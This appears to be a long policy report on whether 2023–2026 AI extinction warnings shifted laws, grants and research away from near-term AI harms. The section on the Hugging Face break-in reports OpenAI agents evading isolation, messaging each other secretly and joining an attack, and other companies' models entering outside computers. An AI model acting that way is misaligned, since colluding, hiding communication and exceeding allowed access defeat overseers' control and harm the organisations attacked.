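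The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that defining safety mainly by extreme risks would leave every existing AI system outside international governance. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, written after the summit, the computer scientist Wendy Hall (2023) urged the hosts of later summits to also address problems that already affect communities.

However, the summit would probably not have happened without concern about catastrophe, so the three roundtables would not otherwise have gone to present harms. Preparing for the summit may have taken some of ministers' and officials' time away from present harms, but that is much harder to measure.

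The UK government announced at Bletchley that South Korea and France would host the next summits. The Seoul meeting took place on 21–22 May 2024, within a week of Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, but governments had been planning it since November 2023. At the meeting, sixteen companies promised to define the level of risk at which they would stop developing a model. The hosts also added innovation and inclusion to the agenda.

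The February 2025 meeting in Paris, the AI Action Summit, no longer had "safety" in its title. It dealt largely with investment, work, the environment and AI in the public interest, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. India called the next meeting, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. Within 15 months of Bletchley, catastrophic risk was no longer the main subject of the summits, and some near-term subjects received more attention. Complaints like Hall's may have contributed to this change, but France also wanted to attract AI companies, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment on the eve of the Paris meeting.

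Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make child abuse images.

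Critics of the extinction warnings can fairly cite this as a case of a public body choosing severe risks over bias. But the programme added fraud and child abuse, which are present harms too. The new name may also have suited a government that wanted good relations with the Trump administration, which disliked talk of both safety and bias.

### The repeal of the American order

Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to an update to *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Executive Order* (Werner, 2023). Three days later he signed a replacement calling for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, where they accused Biden of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

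The repeal of Biden's order hurt both camps. Federal agencies no longer had his instructions on discrimination, and companies no longer had to report their safety tests. Neither camp's loss resulted from the other's success. The outcome gives some support to Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that hostility to AI ethics also hurt work on catastrophic risk, since the repealed order had covered both.

Work on near-term harms probably lost more government support than work on catastrophic risks. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A month later, the White House's AI plan recommended removing references to misinformation and diversity from the federal AI risk management framework. Republicans had opposed that kind of work for years, and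 their opposition did not depend on warnings about extinction.

### State laws on frontier models, deepfakes and chatbots

Congress has passed few AI laws, but the states have passed many. Stanford University's AI Index counted 131 state laws related to AI in 2024, up from 49 in 2023. By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). These figures do not separate measures on catastrophic risk from those on bias or fraud, so they show that the volume of legislation grew but not which camp's share of it grew.

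California offers the clearest comparison because the same governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on bills about both catastrophic risk and deepfakes. State senator Scott Wiener outlined a bill on catastrophic risk in September 2023, four months after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The center's political arm co-sponsored the full version, an unusually direct link between a warning and a bill. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size, whether or not people used them in risky settings. In the month before the veto, he had signed 17 other AI bills, including several on deepfakes.

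In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI laws within two weeks, one addressing catastrophic risks and the other harms already occurring. SB 53 requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. SB 243 was introduced three months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death, and Garcia campaigned for it.

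| Law | Main subject | Introduced | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (federal) | Sexual deepfakes | June 2024 | May 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | January 2025 | September 2025 |
| SB 243 (California) | Companion chatbots, especially for children | January 2025 | October 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | March 2025 | December 2025 |
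| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Independent assessment and auditing of AI | February 2025 | September 2026 |

The dates in the last row are misleading, because Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic could at most have affected Newsom's decision to sign the two laws. Newsom announced them on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, but legislators had introduced both bills 19 months earlier, and in election years they must finish voting by 31 August. SB 813 provides for independent organisations to assess frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

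A fast response to a surge in coverage may also fail to become law. Within a week of the Taylor Swift deepfakes of January 2024, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of such images sue. The Senate passed it that July, but the session ended without a House vote. The Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images within 48 hours of a complaint, came months after the surge and became law. Its sponsors, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, said they were acting for teenage victims in Texas and New Jersey.

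State efforts to address AI's near-term harms also suffered setbacks. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots and another that would have limited employers' use of AI to discipline or dismiss workers, because he thought both were too broad. In Colorado, legislators postponed a law against discrimination by AI systems from February to June 2026 after companies complained about its cost. These objections were about business and drafting, and did not depend on concern about extinction.

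In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This was the largest threat to those laws, and child-safety groups, catastrophic risk campaigners and state officials from both parties all opposed it. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

### How the European Union's law changed

The EU's AI Act is useful evidence because readers can compare its successive drafts. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal mainly concerned uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and had almost nothing about general-purpose models. National governments had agreed to add some rules for those models by December 2022, and the European Parliament proposed more in June 2023. Negotiators agreed the final version in December 2023, with extra duties for the most capable models because of their "systemic risk".

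The change had begun before any of the 2023 warnings, so progress in AI itself is the more likely cause. The warnings may still have made the final rules stricter. The law also kept its rules on hiring and policing, which address present harms.

A second change followed in 2026. The Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. It argued that technical standards were not ready, and wanted to reduce costs for European companies. After the Grok scandal of January 2026, legislators added a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images.

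The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. It postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The nudification ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban's timing and subject strongly suggest that the scandal led to it.

Britain reacted to Grok even faster. In June 2025, Parliament had passed a law making it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults without consent, but the government had not yet brought the offence into force. In January 2026, while the scandal was still in the news, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that she would do so, and the offence took effect in February. The surge in coverage therefore affected only the law's timing.

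The EU's postponement was a serious setback for work on near-term harms, because people rejected for a job or a loan by biased software must wait 16 more months for the Act's main protections. Critics of the extinction warnings could add that the rules for the most capable models had started on time, in August 2025. However, those rules apply to only a few companies, and the Commission had a code of practice ready, whereas the high-risk duties affect thousands of businesses and depend on standards that were not yet finished.

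### The Hugging Face break-in

The independent evaluator METR investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 of its agents from one another, but METR found that they had communicated on a message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta soon acknowledged that their own models had entered other organisations' computers. These incidents are the main alternative to Coxon's resignation as an explanation for Congress's activity that autumn.

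| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Draft of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt new data centres |
| 4 June | House draft that would override state AI laws for three years |
| July | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Bill to let the government shut down dangerous models |
| 3 September | Bill on security standards for AI agents; Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a ban on superintelligence |
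| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 10 September | First report of a bipartisan safety bill in the Senate |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill |
| 29 September | Senate talks stall |
| 30 September | Senate hearing on AI agents |
| 7 October | Democrats release a framework on catastrophic risks and a draft on lawsuits over AI harm |

The first response, a bill of 23 July, came before Coxon had said anything. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Its sponsor, the Democrat Ted Lieu, said it would prevent "catastrophic harm". *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked the bill to the break-in, and *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin,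 2026) did the same for the bill on security standards. The resignation gave Lieu another chance to promote his existing proposal, and he repeated his call for a kill switch.

The break-in was still the main topic of discussion three weeks after Coxon's posts. Republican Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about it and then chaired a hearing titled "Rogue AI". Sam Altman declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley asked why the law should not simply apply "if you break it, you pay for it" to developers whose systems cause damage.

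A liability rule of that kind could help both camps, since it would apply to an agent that attacks a hospital and perhaps also to a chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm. Two proposals on 7 October dealt with similar issues, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A House Democrat's draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, while Senator Maria Cantwell's framework addressed "catastrophic" risks. Cantwell wanted a federal role in testing, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

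The effects of the break-in and the resignation cannot be completely separated. Coxon thought that recent incidents had made people more willing to listen, so those incidents may account for some of his influence. Legislators also learned about the incidents partly from the news. But the bills of July and early September show that Congress would have had something to debate even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic.

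### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders was already drafting a pause bill when Coxon resigned, according to paddo. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, confirms this, as it is dated 3 September, five days before the resignation. It describes the agents' secret messages at length and mentions the use of AI to create new viruses. Sanders also referred to the coverage: "Nearly every day, there is a frightening new story" about companies losing control of their technology.

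*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would ban the development and deployment of two kinds of superintelligence: systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar also pointed to a ban on "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or help design weapons of mass destruction.

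The bill's main provisions did not change between the announcement and the unveiling on 23 September, as they might have if the resignation had shaped them. The first announcement already included the ban, the pause, the new agency and prison sentences of up to 20 years.

Coxon's resignation may have helped the bill find supporters by making it easier for employees of AI companies to speak publicly, though some might have done so anyway. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One was Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, who said that the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

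Sanders had been interested in AI for much longer. He gave a Senate speech on it in February 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026) and then proposed a halt to new data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) lists conditions for lifting the halt, including protecting privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity", sharing economic gains with workers and keeping electricity prices down. The findings in a draft of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), begin with experts' warnings of catastrophe.

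One politician used both camps' concerns to support the March bill. His September bill is narrower and deals almost entirely with catastrophe. Extinction risk may have been replacing jobs and civil rights among his priorities, or he may have wanted a separate bill for a separate problem.

The ban remains a proposal. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

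### The Senate talks after Coxon's resignation

The strongest evidence that Coxon influenced policy comes from the Senate. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. The negotiators were Cruz, Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. According to LaCasse's account of the report, people familiar with the talks said that the resignation had largely motivated the bill.

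That explanation came from anonymous sources two days after the event. OpenAI also lobbied congressional offices on 9 September to pass safety legislation. The bill was almost ready to introduce within two days, so it may have relied on earlier work. Still, Cruz called Coxon's posts "scary as hell", according to paddo. He had led the Senate campaign for the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, so if the warning moved him to consider new duties for AI companies, it was a real change in his position.

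The senators discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators also wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models and that the draft would override state AI laws.

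Through that last provision, an extinction warning could have set back work on near-term harms. If the override had been broad enough to cancel state laws on children's chatbots or discrimination, people would have lost existing protections in return for rules on future dangers. The idea was in the 2025 moratorium and in the House draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered in June, so it did not come from the warning. But fear of catastrophe might have persuaded some legislators to accept it in exchange for a safety law.

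The talks soon ran out of time. On 15 September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) presented their push as an unusual show of agreement. The next day, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described Congress as having essentially no chance left to act before the November elections. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill, so any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

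The report of failure came less than three weeks after the report of momentum. This reversal fits Anthony Downs's attention cycle, in which enthusiasm fades once people see what a solution would cost, but an approaching election would also explain it. The only federal system for reviewing new models at the time was voluntary. The White House had described it to companies in August, before Coxon resigned, and had not published the details by 10 September.

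### Burnham's Manchester Compact

By 22 September, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham was promising to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a global AI agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). That was two weeks after Coxon's resignation, but Britain's turn in the presidency had nothing to do with AI.

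Burnham gave more detail on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans will always control AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out this principle. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure and independent checks could serve either camp, though Burnham's main argument was about control. So far the compact is only a plan for negotiations.

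According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham pointed to the AI Security Institute's recent finding of "significant limitations" in current safety methods, with no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. He also pointed to a cyberattack on his government's work and pensions ministry the previous week, saying there was evidence that AI had assisted it.

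The institute was founded during the 2023 surge in media coverage, and its findings were still influencing ministers three years later. This fits Downs's point that such institutions outlast the attention that produced them.

Burnham's Labour government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate the few companies building the most powerful models and to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Creating such deepfakes has been an offence since February 2026, but the promised rules for AI companies are not yet in place.

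## Whether grant money moved from one camp to the other

Donors gave far more to catastrophic risk work in 2026 than in 2023. The largest increases came from people who had never been major funders of near-term harms work, so little money seems to have moved from one camp to the other. Foundations that support near-term harms work also promised more over those years, but their camp's share of AI philanthropy almost certainly fell.

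Nobody can calculate exactly how grant money is split between the two camps. Funding for catastrophic risk work is easy to add up because it depends on a few large donors, most of whom publish their grants. Funding for work on near-term harms is harder to total because it comes from many foundations, which often record the grants under civil rights, labour or journalism. Apparently nobody has published a yearly total for it.

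### Catastrophic risk funding since 2019

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) is the largest funder of catastrophic risk work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that grants from its catastrophic risk programmes, which also cover pandemics, grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 but did not increase much in 2023. The steep rise therefore came before the extinction warnings of 2023.

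Growth resumed in 2024. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million that year to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $351 million in 2025 and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder has been Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, grew less steadily. The yearly totals below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety projects. They cover all the fund's causes, but about 86% of its 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The last column lists announcements by foundations that support work on near-term harms, not their yearly spending.

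| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving, AI risk | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Near-term harms: main announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $46 million | $33 million | Ten foundations pledge over $200 million, with no clear timetable |
| 2024 | $168 million | $41 million | |
| 2025 | $351 million | $35 million | Humanity AI coalition pledges $500 million over five years |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | $64 million | Humanity AI awards its first $8 million in pooled grants |

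The jump in the first column between 2023 and 2024 may partly reflect a change of definition. The 2023 figure comes from Open Philanthropy's public grants database, while the later ones are the organisation's own totals for a particular set of programmes. Berger (2025) warned in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the database gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" because it left out most grants that Open Philanthropy recommended to other donors. Manifund could not find Coefficient's largest AI safety grant in the database, $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution. An estimate based on the database alone would therefore be too low for recent growth.

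Funders also commit money before grantees spend it. Coefficient's 2026 total includes more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three, or about $35 million and $23 million a year. If many of its other large grants also last several years, its grantees will spend much less than $1 billion in 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund grew in 2026 mostly because of a second donor. Of the $63.13 million recommended in its main round, Tallinn provided $34.10 million, close to the fund's total for 2025, and Moskovitz provided the other $29.03 million. The two best-documented funders of catastrophic risk work therefore both depend on Moskovitz, so one person's decision can look like a trend across the field.

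The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individual researchers, shrank while some other funds grew. It gave about $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, according to Manifund. It closed in August 2026, and a smaller fund with a narrower focus on AI replaced it.

Governments also became important funders. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* says public money overtook philanthropy around 2023. In April 2023 the British government alone announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. That was more than Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave to AI safety that year, though Britain planned to spend it over more than one year. The plan predated the pause letter, so neither the letter nor the later extinction statement can explain it.

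British spending on present harms continued after the taskforce began. In June 2023, the government announced £31 million for Responsible AI UK, a university research programme whose work includes fairness and accountability. Ministers funded both camps within two months, though a public budget can still force a choice between them.

### Ford's grants to two organisations

Erich Grunewald included a table of foundation grants in his case against the distraction argument. Comparing the grant totals directly is misleading because the grants last for different lengths of time. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. The total slightly more than doubled, but the annual amount nearly quadrupled, from about $0.11 million to $0.44 million.

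The same calculation for the Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute, Timnit Gebru's organisation, raises the increase from an apparent 10% to 65%. The MacArthur Foundation, another major American funder, also supported both organisations.

| Grant | Total | Years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to Algorithmic Justice League, 2021 | $0.57 million | 5 | $0.11 million |
| Ford to Algorithmic Justice League, August 2023 | $1.33 million | 3 | $0.44 million |
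| MacArthur to Algorithmic Justice League, 2023 | $0.50 million | 2 | $0.25 million |
| Ford to DAIR, 2021 | $1.00 million | 3 | $0.33 million |
| MacArthur to DAIR, 2021 | $1.00 million | 2 | $0.50 million |
| Ford to DAIR, August 2023 | $1.10 million | 2 | $0.55 million |

The measured growth also depends on the starting year. Ford had given the Algorithmic Justice League about $0.2 million in each of 2019 and 2020. If those were one-year grants, Ford's support roughly doubled between 2020 and 2023 instead of quadrupling.

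MacArthur's grants also complicate the result for DAIR. In 2022, the two foundations together were giving it about $0.83 million a year. After both 2021 grants ended, the table shows only Ford's $0.55 million a year. Grunewald compiled the table in December 2023, so it could not include any later awards that might have filled the gap.

Two organisations cannot represent the whole field, and these two are especially unrepresentative because Joy Buolamwini and Gebru are among its most famous members. A foundation that feared critics were losing attention might have supported them first. A little-known group that audits welfare software could have lost its funding in the same month without anyone noticing.

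The table also starts with funders who already supported work on near-term harms, so it would not include a donor who chose catastrophic risk instead. A better test would follow the income of every organisation working on AI's present harms in 2022, including those that later closed, over the next few years.

### What foundations promised and what they paid

On 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten American foundations would put more than $200 million into AI in the public interest. The group included Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, the Omidyar Network and Open Society Foundations. The announcement suggests that the extinction warnings five months earlier had not persuaded these foundations to abandon present harms.

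It is unclear how much of the $200 million was new. MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* said the foundations were "collectively contributing" it, and a White House fact sheet archived by the American Presidency Project said they "have collectively committed" it. But Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* said they "have $200 million invested", which suggests that the figure included existing grants. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported that members had already begun distributing grants, while Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition* (2023) referred to grantmaking "in the coming years".

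The Omidyar Network soon launched its own AI fund, worth $30 million according to an Axios report cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. That money may have been part of Omidyar's contribution to the $200 million, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

A larger coalition, Humanity AI, followed in October 2025. Its ten founders pledged $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Six of the ten (Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard) had also joined the 2023 pledge, so some of the earlier $200 million could have come from the same continuing grant programmes as the new pledge.

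Humanity AI announced "more than $18 million" in new grants in May 2026, but Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* shows that it had awarded only $8 million and set aside the other $10 million for a later call. Of the $8 million, ten organisations, including DAIR and the AI Now Institute, received $500,000 each. The other $3 million went to a project led by the research institute Data & Society, which will give communities a say in how AI develops.

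The $8 million is only 1.6% of the pledge, but it understates what the foundations had spent. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* reported that members would begin coordinating their own grants in autumn 2025 and pool money the following year. Ford or MacArthur may therefore have given much more outside the pooled fund.

Some of the money will also support work outside the near-term harms camp. Kinfolk Tech uses technology and art to preserve memory, and the Council on Foreign Relations studies AI's consequences for the United States and the world. The Pulitzer Center, by contrast, trains journalists to report on AI, so its grant could both pay for work on present harms and increase coverage of them.

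The $10 million call opened on 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Ford had announced it in May, so the timing is not evidence of an attempt to win back attention from extinction risk. According to Humanity AI (2026), applications had to concern education, jobs or culture. That left out democracy and security, two of the coalition's five priorities. Security includes automated decisions about credit.

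Funders of catastrophic risk work have also failed to deliver promised money. When FTX collapsed in 2022, some grantees of its Future Fund never received the money they had been promised, and others had to return what they had received. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign of that programme by November 2026. In June 2026, the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI's dangers. Five months later, it had not published a list of the grants.

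### Whether the same donors fund both camps

Scott Alexander argued in 2021 that donors to catastrophic risk work would otherwise have funded causes unrelated to AI. The funding records mostly support him. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Tallinn belonged to the 2023 coalition or to Humanity AI, and neither had been a major funder of groups such as DAIR.

The Packard Foundation is the clearest exception. In October 2023, it joined Tallinn, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several AI companies in committing over $10 million to research on testing the most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates*. A week later, it joined the $200 million pledge. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists discuss how to reduce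 AI's risks.

These sums are too small to have taken much money from work on near-term harms. Even if Packard would otherwise have given the whole $450,000 to that camp, the loss would have been less than Humanity AI's single grant to DAIR. Packard also continued to support both coalitions, so it did not switch sides. The Omidyar Network did not object to covering both concerns either. In its *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, one of the network's executives hoped to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms".

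No large foundation appears to have dropped near-term harms work in favour of catastrophic risk. Four members of the 2023 pledge, including Open Society Foundations, were not among Humanity AI's founders, but a foundation can make its own grants without joining a coalition.

In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, part of the catastrophic risk camp, about $4 million. A month later the center published the extinction statement, the best-known warning of that year. In October, Open Philanthropy awarded it a further $1,866,559 as an "exit grant" meant to cover about one year of operations, according to the funder's *Center for AI Safety* (2023), which gave no reason for the exit. The center was thus due to lose a major funder within 18 months of the statement, despite the worldwide publicity.

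Even if the two camps have separate donors, one may have received money that would otherwise have gone to the other. Someone who became interested in AI during a surge in media coverage may have considered both camps and chosen to fund work on catastrophic risk. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. Nobody knows what its clients would have funded if they had first heard about AI from a story on facial recognition.

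Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million to AI safety on 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon's resignation. The surge may have affected the timing, but his foundation had supported similar work since 2023. He spread the commitment over three to seven years, or roughly €7–17 million a year.

### Why catastrophic risk funding grew

Open Philanthropy's decision to expand began with losses in 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, along with the Future Fund, which had given about $32 million to AI safety between February and August. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Its collapse more than halved the money he expected other donors and Open Philanthropy to devote to catastrophic risks.

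This made each remaining dollar look more useful. By default, Open Philanthropy assumes that the benefit of funding a field grows with the logarithm of the total:

B = k ln F

If the benefit of an extra dollar is roughly inversely proportional to the field's total funding, halving that funding roughly doubles the benefit. The loss of a large donor would then give other donors a reason to spend more, even if public interest stayed the same.

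Open Philanthropy began reviewing its priorities at the end of 2022, before the pause letter. It decided to aim to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it could find good enough projects. Berger said the attention to AI had influenced the review, along with the FTX collapse and changes in the organisation's assets. He thought the publicity had made AI risk less neglected as a topic, but he still saw little money for it from other philanthropists, so Open Philanthropy was as eager as ever to be involved. New laws, international meetings and government institutes also suggested that grants could now achieve more, and continued progress in AI had convinced him that the subject was more important.

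This is better evidence than timing alone, because the funder cited the attention as a reason. The 2023 warnings helped create the political interest Berger described, so they probably contributed to the later growth. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also contributed to that interest, and Berger did not say how much weight he gave to each.

The expansion came partly at the expense of global health. Open Philanthropy cut its planned donations to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help poor people, to $100 million a year. Berger also gave other reasons for the cut, including GiveWell's success in attracting new donors. *Historical EA funding data*, an analysis of giving connected with the effective altruism movement, found that funding for AI had risen while funding for other catastrophic risks had stayed about the same. Its author concluded that the extra AI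 money was either new or came from causes such as global health. The author later withdrew some early conclusions about the decline in overall funding after adding missing data.

If that is right, work on catastrophic AI risk competed for money mainly with malaria nets rather than with audits of biased software. That competition may have eased. Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that it was also significantly increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare that year.

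Coefficient published that statement on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, but it had already committed $352 million in August alone. It attributed the increase to rapid progress in AI, which had persuaded many experts that transformative systems might arrive within a few years. It also expected a wave of new donations and wanted organisations to be ready to use them.

### Wealth from AI companies

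The growth of AI companies has also created new donors. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become one of the largest funders of AI safety. Manifund estimates that it will give $250 million in 2026, although the estimate is based partly on grants the foundation had not yet published.

The foundation's safety programme covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so the two camps could compete directly for its money. More funding for model safety might leave less for research on teenagers and chatbots, or the foundation might increase both. Nobody can tell which happened until the foundation publishes the grants.

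The OpenAI Foundation also announced $50 million for 163 community nonprofits in *Supporting Communities* (2026), an average of about $307,000 each, after a first fund of the same size in 2025. The grants help groups explore uses of AI in services, the arts and local journalism. Recipients can decide not to use AI at all, but most of the grants don't fund research or advocacy on the harms AI causes.

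Funding from an AI company's foundation is a poor substitute for independent money for a group whose work involves criticising that company. The same problem affects catastrophic risk campaigners who want to stop the companies. The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety and international cooperation, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

### US federal cuts to research on bias and misinformation

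The clearest loss of funding for work on near-term harms came from the US government. On 18 April 2025, three months after the change of administration, the National Science Foundation (NSF) said it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation in ways that could restrict Americans' speech. It began cancelling grants on misinformation and diversity, and ended more than 1,000 within weeks. A federal judge later ordered the NSF to restore many of the University of California's grants.

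Many of the cancelled projects concerned science education and had nothing to do with AI. Apparently nobody has published a separate total for research on AI bias and misinformation, so the size of this camp's loss is unknown. The cause is clearer, since the cuts were consistent with Republicans' long-standing opposition to such research, and the NSF did not cite extinction or any other AI danger as a reason for them.

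The federal government continued to fund some research that catastrophic risk campaigners value. In autumn 2026, the NSF and the defence research agency DARPA were inviting universities to apply for awards of about $1.5 million each through AI Forge, a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. Federal priorities therefore moved towards the catastrophic risk camp's subjects and away from the other camp's, though politics explains the cuts better than extinction warnings do.

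An earlier change at the NSF looks more like direct competition. From 2020 to 2022, the NSF made awards through a programme on fairness in AI, financed jointly with Amazon and worth up to $20 million. In February 2023, it announced another $20 million programme, on the safety of machine learning systems, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The fairness programme had reached the end of its planned funding, though a critic could see one camp's programme replacing the other's. The NSF announced the safety programme a month before the pause letter and three months before the extinction statement.

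## Whether researchers changed what they work on

Papers on AI safety multiplied after 2023, and by 2025 they outnumbered papers on AI ethics at ten leading conferences. But ethics research also grew, slightly faster than the conferences did, so there is little sign that researchers abandoned it. Most of the new safety papers concerned ways to attack, test or restrain AI models, and very few dealt directly with the catastrophes described in the extinction warnings.

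### Three ways to count papers

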